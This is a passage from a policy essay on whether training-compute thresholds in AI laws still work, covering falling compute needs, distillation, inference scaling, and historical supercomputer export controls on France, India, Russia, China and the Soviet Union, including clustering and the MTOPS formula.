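At the central estimate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need under 2 × 10^25 in a year and under 3 × 10^24 in two years, well below even the European threshold. Hardware is also getting cheaper, and Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the operations a dollar buys on AI chips double about every two years. Together, the two trends would cut the cost of a $70 million training run to about $1 million in two years. The AI thresholds are becoming outdated mainly because methods improve. At the central estimate, this is happening much more quickly than in the 1990s, when the MTOPS limits became outdated mainly because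 computers got faster.

Small developers may gain less than this suggests. Tom Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs a lot but small ones little or not at all. Ho and colleagues assumed the gains were the same at every scale because they had too little data to check. If Davidson is right, a group with modest hardware cannot count on a sixfold saving every year.

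Distillation has the opposite effect, because a developer can train a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher" and get nearly the same capability with much less compute. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate, so the reduction in compute could be more than sixfold for someone with access to a strong teacher. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law firm note, describes how a student could stay below 10^25 operations this way. The EU act might still cover it, since regulators can also classify a model by its benchmark results. American laws that define a frontier model by compute alone are easier to avoid. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats distillation as one of several ways to reach comparable capabilities while staying entirely below the legal thresholds.

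### Anthropic's figures

The best evidence so far on how much compute leading models take to train came in December 2026 from Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 operations to train. Outside estimates had usually been too high. The LessWrong forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relayed the company's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so it is not low because it omits the later stages of training.

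"Most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more compute. If so, a threshold of 10^26 still covers the strongest models. It misses others that were at or near the frontier when they were released, and New York's definition does not count those as frontier models. The European threshold, which looked strict beside the American one in 2024, now seems better placed.

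Kaplan was responding to a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports figures from the reply that bear on the second link in Heim and Koessler's chain. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on a broad index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than any of them, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Most of the difference in capability came from reinforcement learning, which hardly changes pretraining loss.

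Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. Something similar now seems true of training compute. A very large, competently executed run is still good evidence that the model will be capable, but a smaller run is no longer good evidence that the model will be weak. This is a problem for using compute as a first filter, because exempting smaller models from closer examination depends more on the inference that they are weak than on the inference that larger ones are capable.

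Despite these figures, compute still matters. Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a note for the research organisation Epoch AI, Josh You put Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million for all of 2023. At Heim and Koessler's price, a training run of 10^26 operations would account for less than 1 per cent of that quarter's spending. Much of the rest presumably goes on experiments to find better methods and on running models for customers. A company's total compute may therefore be a better guide to who will build the most capable models than the compute used in any one run. New York and California already go some way towards judging the company rather than the run by adding a revenue test.

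### Compute spent when a model runs

More compute can also improve a model's performance after training, by letting it reason at length about each question or produce many answers and choose the best. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, calculated how this affects the thresholds in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Earlier research suggested that ten times more compute at run time often improves performance as much as three to ten times more pretraining compute. Under a rule of thumb in the middle of that range, a model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual compute per question would perform like one trained with nearly 10^27.

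Ord notes that many methods stop improving long before that point, although developers were quickly raising the limit. OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. The gains are largest on problems where a program can check the answer, as in some mathematics and programming, and where a person would need a long time to think. Extra compute should therefore help more with finding flaws in software than with laboratory biology, where checking an answer may take an experiment.

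Ord doubts that regulators can fix the thresholds by counting run-time compute as well. The laws classify models as dangerous or harmless, but the same model could be either, depending on how much run-time compute its user applies. Regulators could instead cover models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, if their developers have trained them to make good use of long reasoning. Ord concedes that this would make the rule more complicated and less clear about which models it covers.

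### Train once, use many times

The increasing compute needed to run models also affects the largest difference between AI and the weapons simulations of the 1990s. Someone who wanted to simulate a warhead or a submarine needed access to a computer that could run the calculation. The submarine designers needed 2,000 runs of their acoustic model, and a rival navy that stole the software would still have needed the computer time to do its own runs. Export controls on computers therefore directly restricted the people they were meant to stop.

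With AI, one developer performs the huge training calculation once, and the result is a file. Other people can then use the model without needing the hardware that trained it, by renting it through the developer's service, downloading it if the developer has published the weights, or stealing it.

Only two of the six operations in the six-operations rule go into predicting a token, so the 0.9-trillion-parameter model in the earlier example needs about 1.8 trillion operations to produce one. A million tokens, enough text for several long books, would take about 1.8 × 10^18 operations. A single A100 could do that much arithmetic in less than two hours, although the user would need about two dozen such chips to hold the model in memory. The training run took more than fifty million times as many operations.

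This asymmetry is the best reason for regulating training. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments cannot find every computer running a dangerous model, because each copy needs little hardware and copies spread easily. Training happens earlier, in a few large facilities. But the same asymmetry limits what chip controls can do about misuse. Denying a country advanced chips may stop its companies from training a leading model. It does not stop anyone there from using a model that others have trained and released.

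Much then depends on how people get access to the model. A developer that rents out its model can refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Supercomputer makers in the early 1990s had comparable oversight only when a licence required them to monitor the machine after the sale. A developer that publishes the weights gives up this oversight, and users can then run the model themselves and fine-tune it cheaply.

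If models come to rely on very heavy computing at run time, hardware will again constrain users. Ord expects stolen and openly published models to be less dangerous in that case, because whoever runs them has to pay for the reasoning. Serving as many customers as an AI company does would cost far more than training the model. Someone planning a single attack needs much less computing, and in 2024 Heim and Koessler put the rent of a leading AI chip at about $1.80 an hour.

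## What happened when states were denied computers

The United States refused or delayed computer exports to France in the 1960s, India in the 1980s, Russia in the 1990s and China in the 2010s. These cases can help show what weapons designers do without fast computers. Each is a rough natural experiment, an event that nobody arranged for research but that may still reveal cause and effect. The experiments are rough because officials chose which countries to refuse, and because nobody can observe what the same country would have done if it had received its computers on time.

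The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964), the policy behind the refusals to France, contains a useful standard for judging them all. It told departments to withhold anything likely to help French nuclear forces by "significantly affecting timing, quality or costs". By that standard, a refusal could succeed even if France got its weapon, provided the weapon came later, worked less well or cost more.

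### France and the hydrogen bomb

France exploded its first atomic bomb in February 1960, and its weapons scientists, who worked in the military division of the French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), regarded the hydrogen bomb as the obvious next step. In 1964 the American firm Control Data announced the CDC 6600, the fastest computer of its day, and IBM announced a competitor. The CEA was interested in both.

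In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President’s Special Assistant*, Dean Rusk considered two pending computer sales. He thought the main issue was whether blocking them would have a large enough "inhibiting effect" on the French programme to be justified, but he made no recommendation. In the same letter, he urged the White House to let France have 63 kilograms of uranium-235, because the two countries had an agreement and a refusal would cause the French only minor technical inconvenience.

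Washington refused the licence in May 1965, according to *Les supercalculateurs* (Mounier-Kuhn, 2013), although some accounts put the refusal a year later. In October 1966 the French finance minister, Michel Debré, and the US Treasury Secretary, Henry Fowler, reached a compromise that let the CEA's civil side, but not its weapons division, buy large American computers. The civil side received a CDC 6600 in October 1967 and an IBM 360/91 in 1968.

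France tested its first hydrogen bomb in August 1968, while the ban on computer exports to its weapons division was still in force. By then the civil side of the same organisation had owned a CDC 6600 for ten months, so the ban worked only if France kept its promise not to use that machine for weapons work.

The refusal probably helped persuade de Gaulle's government to launch its computer programme, the Plan Calcul, in 1966. The government also had another reason to act, because General Electric had taken control of Bull, the leading French computer maker, in 1964. The programme did little to replace the refused machines, though popular accounts often present it as the result of the refusal and as France's way around the embargo. Mounier-Kuhn describes its aim as a range of medium-sized business computers, with only vague plans for a large one. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a study based on the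 programme's archives, finds that the state set out to create a self-supporting industry and ended up as its funder, entrepreneur and customer. The programme could not have contributed much to the bomb, which was tested less than two years after the new national computer company was founded.

The weapons division relied on computers it already had. Pierre Billaud, a physicist on the project, and Venance Journé wrote in 2008 that these included American machines such as an IBM Stretch, the world's fastest computer until the CDC 6600. They also wrote that hydrogen bomb research lacked official support before 1966, and that a tip from a foreign source sped up the work.

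The weapons division's history, published by the CEA (2025), gives other reasons for the slow progress. When the division proposed a hydrogen warhead for France's future submarines in 1961, the armed forces chose an improved fission weapon that looked easier to build. De Gaulle did not officially make the hydrogen bomb a priority until January 1966, and the French enrichment plant did not produce its first ingot of very highly enriched uranium until 1967. The CEA attributes the final breakthrough to physics and laboratory work.

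The test came about 31 months after de Gaulle set the priority, so a lack of computing power is unlikely to have caused a long delay. China was under a far stricter American embargo and had much weaker computers, yet it went from its first atomic test in October 1964 to a hydrogen bomb in June 1967. France took eight and a half years over the same step. These accounts don't rule out that a faster computer would have saved the French some months or some failed designs.

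### What Kissinger thought a refusal would achieve

The French ban remained in place for years after the test. In 1974 IBM asked the US government whether to pursue a sale to the French weapons designers, and officials advised against it. Meanwhile, Control Data was negotiating to sell the same customer a CDC 7600, the successor to the 6600. Henry Kissinger had told the French that Washington would consider the request sympathetically. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, Jan Lodal and Helmut Sonnenfeldt told Kissinger in 1975 that officials were reluctant to approve the licence because their only written guidance still forbade it. IBM had found out about the deal and was furious.

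In May 1976 Kissinger recommended an exception in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*. He called the computer "highly important" to the French and expected it to be particularly useful for designing warheads and testing them underground. But he thought a refusal would not stop France from developing its nuclear forces, "though it may slow that process somewhat". He also worried that the French might try to make do by combining several less advanced American computers they already owned, an arrangement similar to the clusters that undermined the MTOPS limits almost twenty years later.

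According to the memorandum, refusing the sale would delay the programme for an unknown length of time but not stop it. This is the clearest estimate in the French record of what a refusal would do, and it came from an official with access to the intelligence. However, Kissinger wanted the sale for diplomatic reasons, so the memorandum may play down the benefits of refusing.

### India and the Cray

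India made two separate requests for a Cray supercomputer, and they turned out differently. The usual story includes only one request, which the United States refused, leading India to build its own.

In the mid-1980s India wanted a Cray X-MP for weather forecasting. A paper from UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, says that delays in getting it were the main reason India launched a national supercomputer mission in 1987. *Supercomputing in India*, a presentation by C-DAC, the centre India created to carry out the mission, says instead that the United States denied the sale. The weather service eventually received a smaller Cray model than it had wanted. Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray* reports that Washington barred the use of Cray machines in Indian space and nuclear research.

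The other request came from the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. HPC Select News' *Unable to Buy a Cray, India Builds Its Own Supercomputers* (1993), summarising a Washington Post report, reports that Cray built a $10 million X-MP for the institute, but the machine never left the factory in Wisconsin. India gave up waiting in December 1992, and Cray used the machine to test spare parts.

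C-DAC built its first supercomputer, the PARAM 8000, in response to the trouble over the weather computer, and delivered it in the summer of 1991, nearly eighteen months before India abandoned the Bangalore purchase. The work took about a hundred people three years. The target was a peak speed above one gigaflop, which C-DAC reached by linking many transputers, processors made by the British firm Inmos. India could get these chips more easily than the American computer they replaced.

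The American refusal to supply one supercomputer helped create several Indian groups that knew how to build them. C-DAC went on to sell thirty PARAM machines, four of them abroad, according to Down To Earth. India's main nuclear weapons laboratory, the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, built its own parallel computers, as did a defence research group.

Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, records how both sides in Washington used the case. Business lobbyists called it a horror story in which the government had created a new competitor for Cray. Supporters of controls replied that India would not have had to build its own machine if it could have bought an equivalent elsewhere, so no foreign rival had taken Cray's sale. That argument is fairly good. They also claimed that four years without the computer had held back India's secret weapons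 work. This depends on what the Indian laboratories would have done with a Cray, and Johnston's account contains no evidence on that. Its dates also fit a wait of about three years better than four.

The timing of India's nuclear tests in May 1998 does not show whether export controls on computers held back its weapons program. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, before the first Cray went on sale. In 1995 it prepared for further tests, then called them off under American pressure. If it was ready to test then, politics explains the three-year delay better than a shortage of computing power does. A Cray might still have improved the designs.

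### American computers in Russian laboratories

Russia's weapons laboratories got American computers despite the refusals. In 1996 the Ministry of Atomic Energy, which ran the laboratories, sought machines from Hewlett-Packard and IBM. Russian officials said they needed them to keep the country's warheads safe and reliable under the nuclear test ban, but American critics feared that Russia would use the machines to design new warheads. The Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says "No" to Supercomputers for Russia's Nuclear Weapon Labs* lists a 780 MTOPS IBM computer bound for Arzamas-16, the laboratory in the closed town of Sarov where the first Soviet bombs were developed. Its speed was well below the 2,000 MTOPS threshold for Russian military buyers, but exporters also needed a licence for a computer they knew was going into nuclear weapons work.

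The administration rejected the applications. In February 1997 the minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that his ministry had bought several Silicon Graphics computers anyway, without a licence, for its other main weapons laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70. Mikhailov boasted that they were ten times faster than anything Russia had had before. Johnston reports that they had a speed of about 4,500 MTOPS, and that the General Accounting Office estimated the laboratory could reach 9,000 or even 14,000 MTOPS by joining them together.

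Silicon Graphics said the buyer had told it the computers were for environmental science. The buyer's website mentioned nuclear explosives, and a Commerce Department handbook for exporters listed the buyer as a weapons laboratory. Sixteen IBM machines also reached Sarov, through a dealer. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 and paid an $8.5 million fine.

Gary Milhollin, who campaigned for tighter controls, told Congress that nobody would have known about the Silicon Graphics sale if Mikhailov had not bragged about it. If he was right, the known cases are a poor guide to how many restricted computers reached weapons laboratories. They also provide almost no evidence of what the laboratories did with the computers. There is no public evidence that either sale led to a new Russian warhead or a better-maintained old one. The Energy Department thought Russia had less to gain from computing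 than any other country of concern.

### China after the 1996 relaxation

China, by contrast, gained easier access to American computers when the United States relaxed its export limits in 1996, and sales rose sharply. In April 1997 William Reinsch, the head of the Commerce Department's export control office, told Congress that 47 American supercomputers were in use in China. The Cox Committee later put the figure at up to 603 high-performance computers since 1996.

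The committee's total combines 23 computers shipped without a licence in 1996, 123 in 1997 and 434 due for shipment in the first nine months of 1998, plus 23 sold under licence since 1994. Most of the total was a forecast of sales in a single year. About 77 per cent of the machines were rated below 4,000 MTOPS, so many were business servers. In 1998, China acquired about 4.5 million ordinary computers that needed no licence, and Chinese companies made most of them.

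American officials rarely learned what the larger computers were used for. China blocked inspections until June 1998, when it signed an agreement that let them confirm where a computer was but not how it was used. By the time the committee reported, the US government had carried out one inspection. The government had separately learned that a Sun Microsystems computer had gone through a Hong Kong dealer to a military institute in Changsha, and Sun got it back in 1997.

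Even with better inspections, the computers' effect on Chinese weapons would have been hard to measure. China carried out its last nuclear test in July 1996, just as the computers began to arrive, and the committee believed China was also using stolen American designs. Any later improvement in its warheads could have come from the computers or the designs, and the end of testing could have caused any later failure.

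### Intel's processors and TaihuLight

In 2013 China's Tianhe-2 became the fastest computer in the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking. The National University of Defense Technology had built it with tens of thousands of Intel processors and planned to add more. In February 2015 the US Commerce Department put the university and three supercomputing centres on its list of restricted buyers, saying it believed their machines were used for "nuclear explosive activities". The department refused Intel a licence for the upgrade.

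In June 2016 a different Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place. It ran at 93 petaflops, or 93 million billion operations a second, nearly three times the speed of Tianhe-2. Its 40,960 processors were designed in China. Many commentators concluded that the refusal had backfired within sixteen months.

Sixteen months is too short to design a processor and build a supercomputer around it. An earlier Sunway computer had already used Chinese processors in 2011, so the programme existed well before the refusal. The refusal may have brought it more money and urgency, but China would very probably have built TaihuLight anyway.

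Tianhe-2, which was denied Intel processors for its upgrade, is the fairer test. The university had planned to raise its peak speed to about 100 petaflops in 2015. It had to develop its own accelerator chips instead, and the upgraded computer did not appear in the ranking until June 2018. The refusal seems to have delayed the project by two to three years, though some of the delay might have happened anyway.

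TaihuLight, the home-built replacement, was also slower than the older Intel-based Tianhe-2 at some of the calculations that worried the Commerce Department. TaihuLight was faster on the TOP500 test, which rewards fast arithmetic, but many physical simulations spend much of their time moving data to and from memory. On a second benchmark that imitates this kind of work, TaihuLight scored 0.37 petaflops in 2016 and Tianhe-2 scored 0.58.

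In 2021 the United States targeted the replacements by restricting more Chinese supercomputer organisations, including the chip designer Phytium, which had relied on Taiwanese factories to make its chips. China had meanwhile stopped entering its newest supercomputers in the ranking, so outsiders lost their best public measure of the effects of later restrictions.

### The chip rules since 2022

In explaining its October 2022 rules, the Commerce Department repeated the old concern that supercomputers could help design weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and added a new one, that AI systems could speed up military decisions and help monitor the Chinese population. The rules covered supercomputers of 100 petaflops or more, leading AI chips, and the equipment to make such chips. In the 1990s the United States had hardly tried to stop other countries from making their own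 processors, but this became a central aim after 2022.

Nvidia responded by designing slower chips for the Chinese market. Its H800 kept most of the arithmetic speed of the restricted H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, so the first rules did not cover it. The Commerce Department extended the rules to cover it in October 2023. Nvidia then produced the H20, which was much slower at arithmetic but had a large, fast memory well suited to running trained models.

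American policy then changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, which in practice stopped sales. In July it said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the chip. By then Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying it. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the revenue going to the government. The H200 has more than six times the rated arithmetic speed of the H20.

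A Commerce Department rule of January 2026 put the H200 decision into effect. Officials had previously refused licences for such chips by default. They would now judge each application separately, provided that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips and the seller's shipments to China stayed below half of its sales to American customers. Stronger chips remained off limits. In November 2026 the department tightened a different part of the system with the rule on computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

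People who agreed that chips matter disagreed about the H200 decision. Supporters argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deprive Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, of customers. Opponents argued that Chinese companies would buy every good chip they could get and keep supporting Huawei. The two sides disagreed about how fast a determined buyer can replace technology it has been denied. India needed about three years to build a computer from imported chips. China has to replace both the chips and the machines that make them, which takes far longer.

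### How far Chinese AI fell behind

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The controls do not explain all of this gap, because Chinese developers were already behind in 2022 and American companies had more money.

The controls also took time to have an effect. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China during the first year of the rules. V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the six-operations rule comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. It competed with American models from earlier the same year. This mostly showed what good engineers could do with chips sold before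 the gap in the rules was closed, though many people took it as proof that the controls had failed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money.

Smuggling weakened the controls by an unknown amount. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had entered China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If both figures are roughly right, smuggled chips were about as important to China as its leading domestic ones, especially since the smuggled chips were generally better.

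Falling compute requirements limit how much delay any shortage can cause. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed falls sixfold each year. At that rate, a developer with American methods but a third of the compute would catch up with today's best model in about seven months. This matches Epoch's figure, probably by coincidence, since both numbers are so uncertain. But the calculation shows why a large difference in hardware could produce a lag of only months.

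The lag in the best model is also a narrow measure of a chip shortage's effects. A country short of chips may match a leading model and still be unable to serve as many users, run as many experiments or operate as many AI agents at once. Those limits matter a good deal for military and economic competition, but less for catastrophic misuse by a small group, which needs only one capable model. Since Beijing began discouraging chip purchases in 2025, part of China's shortage has been its own choice, so later figures will not reflect American export controls alone.

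### Did CoCom work?

The largest case is the Soviet Union, which CoCom cut off from advanced computers for four decades. Galeev and Sastry consider the embargo a success. Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno are more sceptical in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025). They stress how difficult it was for the United States to keep its allies cooperating even against a common enemy, and expect it to be harder with China, a major trading partner of nearly all those allies.

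The record on computers up to the mid-1980s supports Galeev and Sastry. Johnston thinks the supercomputer controls worked in those years because the machines were large, few in number and useless without long-term support from the maker. The US government also refused sales that would have mattered. Under President Carter, it denied the Soviet Union a Cyber 76, a version of the CDC 7600 that Kissinger had wanted French bomb designers to have. Time magazine reported that Defense Department scientists were alarmed at the idea of a Cyber 76 in Moscow, because the Pentagon and the National Security Agency depended on the closely related Cyber 74.

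The Soviet Union fell far behind. A joint study by the American and Russian academies of science found in 1991 that Russian industry could not yet make an equivalent of Intel's 386 processor, which was by then in ordinary American desktop computers. The same year, CoCom judged that the best computers available from outside its member countries reached 26 MTOPS, less than a seventh of the American threshold for a supercomputer.

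But some of that gap would have existed without an embargo. The Soviet government had decided in the late 1960s to copy IBM's computers instead of developing its own designs, which more or less guaranteed that it would stay behind. France, by contrast, could buy almost any American computer it liked, except for its weapons division, and by 1969 it had more large computers than any other country in Europe. Its government was also determined to build a national industry, but the best machine produced under its Plan Calcul only matched a mid-range IBM. If a rich ally with open access to American technology could not keep up, Soviet backwardness is weak evidence of what CoCom achieved.

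The lag also did not keep the Soviet Union from building the weapons that Western governments feared most. It tested a thermonuclear device in 1953 and later built more warheads than the United States. The embargo probably made Soviet computing worse and Soviet weapons work slower and more expensive. Lind and Mastanduno question whether governments can repeat such an effort, and what they would have to give up to do so, but this is compatible with the view that CoCom delayed the Soviet Union. There is sharper disagreement about how long the delay was, which cannot be settled from the Soviet case without some idea of how Soviet industry would have performed with Western computers.

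### Who could afford to wait

The estimates of delay in these cases are mostly short: "somewhat" in Kissinger's judgment of France, two or three years for one Chinese supercomputer, and months for Chinese AI. All are delays to a computer or a model, or guesses about a whole programme, and none is a measured delay to a weapon. To measure that, a historian would need the designers' records of which calculations they postponed and which designs they dropped because they lacked a computer. France has come closest to opening such records, and there the armed forces' preference for a simpler weapon and the shortage of enriched uranium seem to have mattered more than the lack of computers.

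The cases also come from an unusual group of buyers. Washington mainly refused computers to states that already had nuclear scientists, large budgets and a reason to want the fastest machines, and these states were the best able to find another way. India could put a hundred engineers to work for three years, China could pay for its own processors without expecting a profit, and France could run older computers for longer. A terrorist group or a poor state has none of these options, so a refusal that merely annoyed France might have stopped a weaker buyer completely, but only if that buyer needed the computer. The technical studies had concluded that building a simple nuclear weapon did not require such a computer.

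## Audits and measurements of clustering and hardware thresholds

If Washington refused a buyer a fast computer, the buyer could try linking several slower ones, as Kissinger feared the French would. By the late 1990s university departments were linking personal computers into clusters, and in December 2000 the General Accounting Office told Congress that clustering had made the computer export limits ineffective. Some critics of the AI chip rules expect the same thing to happen to them, with developers training powerful models on many scattered machines that need no licence.

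### How a cluster divides a problem

A simulation that divides space into cells is fairly easy to split across a cluster of computers. Each computer takes one block of cells and calculates what happens there during one time step. Before starting the next step, it must swap results with the computers that hold the neighbouring blocks, because what happens in a cell depends on the cells beside it.

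The swapping limits how many computers are worth adding. A cube with 1,000 cells along each side contains a billion cells. If 1,000 computers share it, each has a block of a million cells. About 60,000 of these, or 6 per cent, lie on the faces of the block, and their results have to cross the network at every step. If 8,000 computers share the cube, the proportion is 12 per cent. As more computers are added, each has less arithmetic to do and relatively more data to send, until the processors spend most of their time waiting. A network with higher bandwidth (data carried per second) or lower latency (the delay before each message arrives) allows more computers to be added before this happens.

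Some of the work may not divide at all. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out how much this matters. If a fraction s of a program has to run on one machine and N machines share the rest, then at best

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

If s is 5 per cent, 100 computers run the program about 17 times faster than one does, and no number of computers can make it more than 20 times faster.

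Computers can break a code by trying every key with hardly any need for a network, but the submarine designers' acoustic software was much harder to divide among machines. Specialists consulted by the General Accounting Office said that clusters are also poorly suited to battlefield systems that need immediate answers.

In 1994 Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker, at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, connected 16 ordinary Intel processors using standard office networking and the free Linux operating system. They called the machine Beowulf, and the name came to mean any cluster built from mass-market parts. A buyer could get the parts from many shops and download the software, and no single purchase came near an export limit.

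### The audit of December 2000

In August 2000 President Clinton set the licence limit for China, Russia and similar countries at 28,000 MTOPS. Clusters of readily available parts had already reached about 70,000. A technical committee advising the Commerce Department had reported this in May 1999, and the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory had confirmed it in February 2000. *Export Controls*, the auditors' December report, explained that the new limit was therefore out of date before the president announced it.

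Countries subject to the export controls also had clustering technology. The auditors printed a photograph of a cluster at the Jawaharlal Nehru Centre in India. Another Indian computing centre, which the Commerce Department had listed as a weapons proliferation risk, was advertising its own cluster design. Livermore's analysts wrote that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

Clusters were also cheap. Livermore estimated that linking computers added 10 to 30 per cent to their cost. The system software was widely available, and programming a cluster was no different from programming most other parallel machines. A cluster performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers.

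That last figure complicates the comparison between 70,000 and 28,000, because MTOPS is a theoretical rating. If Livermore meant that a cluster did a third of the work of a purpose-built machine with the same rating, then a 70,000-MTOPS cluster did as much work as a purpose-built machine rated at about 23,000, which China could by then buy without a licence. The limit was still ineffective, because a buyer could add more computers to a cluster, but the clusters of 2000 may not have been far beyond it in useful work.

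Running a cluster was harder than building one. Scientists at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told the auditors that a working centre has to schedule hundreds of separate jobs and move data between computers, disks and archives. Makers of purpose-built machines supplied software for this work, which staff otherwise had to do by hand. Livermore thought India and China would have less trouble with the manual work than the United States, because their skilled labour was plentiful and cheap.

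The auditors found a small part of the market where limits on single machines might still work. A few military problems did not divide well enough to run on clusters. Traditional supercomputers with specialised processors could solve them, and industry experts estimated that about 300 of these machines were sold worldwide each year. The administration had acknowledged that such problems existed but had not identified them. A control on 300 machines a year is much more practical than one on every server, but officials needed to know which problems it was meant to cover.

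### Limits that followed the market

The table shows the rating above which a computer for a civilian buyer in China, Russia or a similar country needed a licence. The figures come from *Export Controls* and from McLoughlin and Fergusson. Military buyers had lower limits, such as 6,500 MTOPS in the 1999 announcement, until the government ended the distinction in August 2000.

| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) | Multiple of the 1996 limit |
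|---|---|---|
| January 1996 (in force) | 7,000 | 1 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 2.9 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 12 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 27 |

The limit rose 27-fold in the 72 months between January 1996 and January 2002, an average doubling time of 72 × ln 2 ÷ ln 27, or about 15 months. The rise was very uneven. Until July 1999 the limit was on course to double about every four years, much more slowly than computers were improving. From then until January 2002 it doubled about every eight months as officials caught up.

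In 1995 Goodman and colleagues expected the uncontrollable level, then 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, to reach about 7,000 by 1997. At that rate, it would have been between 11,000 and 15,000 by mid-1999, a range that included the limit announced that July. Their forecast was therefore a fairly good guide to official policy but a poor one to what a determined buyer could assemble, since clusters were already at 70,000 MTOPS. They had warned that clustering would weaken the controls, and a classified government study had said in 1994 that advances in computing would seriously impair the controls by the turn of the century.

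Officials set the limits in 2000 by looking at what manufacturers were about to sell. Eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS were due in early 2001, so the administration chose a limit of 28,000. The law also required the president to tell Congress about every significant military use of computers up to the new limit and how those uses would affect American security. The auditors counted 172 such uses in the 1998 Stanford study. The president's report covered 22 of them and did not assess how any would affect security. Defense Department officials said they had lacked the resources to do their own study.

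In January 2001 Clinton raised the limit again and said he would prefer to end the computer controls, but the law required him to keep them. In testimony that March, also titled *Export Controls*, the General Accounting Office objected that the administration had concluded that nobody could control computer hardware any longer without properly examining the alternatives. Ending the controls would also end an annual report on who was buying the machines, and that information could help reveal weapons programmes. This was a good argument for keeping some record of buyers even after the limits no longer restricted anyone.

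McLoughlin and Fergusson report that most new desktop computers in 2004 were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so many of them would have needed an export licence under the 1996 rules.

### What the formulas counted

MTOPS was the unit of a measure called composite theoretical performance. The Commerce Department's rules first gave each processor a theoretical performance, TP, based on how many calculations it could do per second and how long the numbers were. A processor that handled 64-bit numbers got full credit, and one limited to 32 bits got two-thirds. The rules then added the processors together at a discount:

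composite performance = TP₁ + c₂TP₂ + c₃TP₃ + …

For separate processors connected by a network, the rules set the coefficient c at 0.75 for the 2nd to 32nd processors, 0.60 for the 33rd to 64th, 0.45 for the 65th to 256th and 0.30 for any after that. If a processor's links carried less than 20 megabytes per second, the rules reduced c further by multiplying it by the actual rate divided by 20.

Suppose a company sold a system of 100 linked processors rated at 600 MTOPS each. Adding the ratings gives 60,000 MTOPS. The formula's discounts reduce this to about 36,000 with fast links, and to about 18,000 with links of 10 megabytes per second. The formula therefore partly accounted for the waiting and uneven division of work that slow real clusters. But it applied only to processors exported as one system. If a buyer imported 100 separate computers and connected them later, each counted as a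 600 MTOPS machine.

The formula was also unreliable for single machines because it depended heavily on the processor's clock speed and ignored how quickly data arrived from memory. At a Defense Department meeting in December 1997, experts found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. By 2000, officials and manufacturers agreed that the measure was no longer valid. In 2001, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argued that no technical measure could capture the performance of a networked system and that the United States should drop the computer controls.

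The government chose a new formula instead. A later General Accounting Office page on its December 2000 recommendations, also titled *Export Controls*, lists only one as carried out. The auditors had asked for experts to examine every way of repairing the controls. In 2004 a panel of officials and industry representatives met and agreed to replace MTOPS with a measure called adjusted peak performance. The auditors had already warned that the alternative measures then under consideration would not address clustering. They had also proposed that the Defense Department work out how to respond to rivals who obtained the computing power, but neither the executive branch nor Congress acted on that proposal.

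The Wassenaar Arrangement adopted the new measure in December 2005:

adjusted peak performance = sum of (weight × peak rate) over all processors

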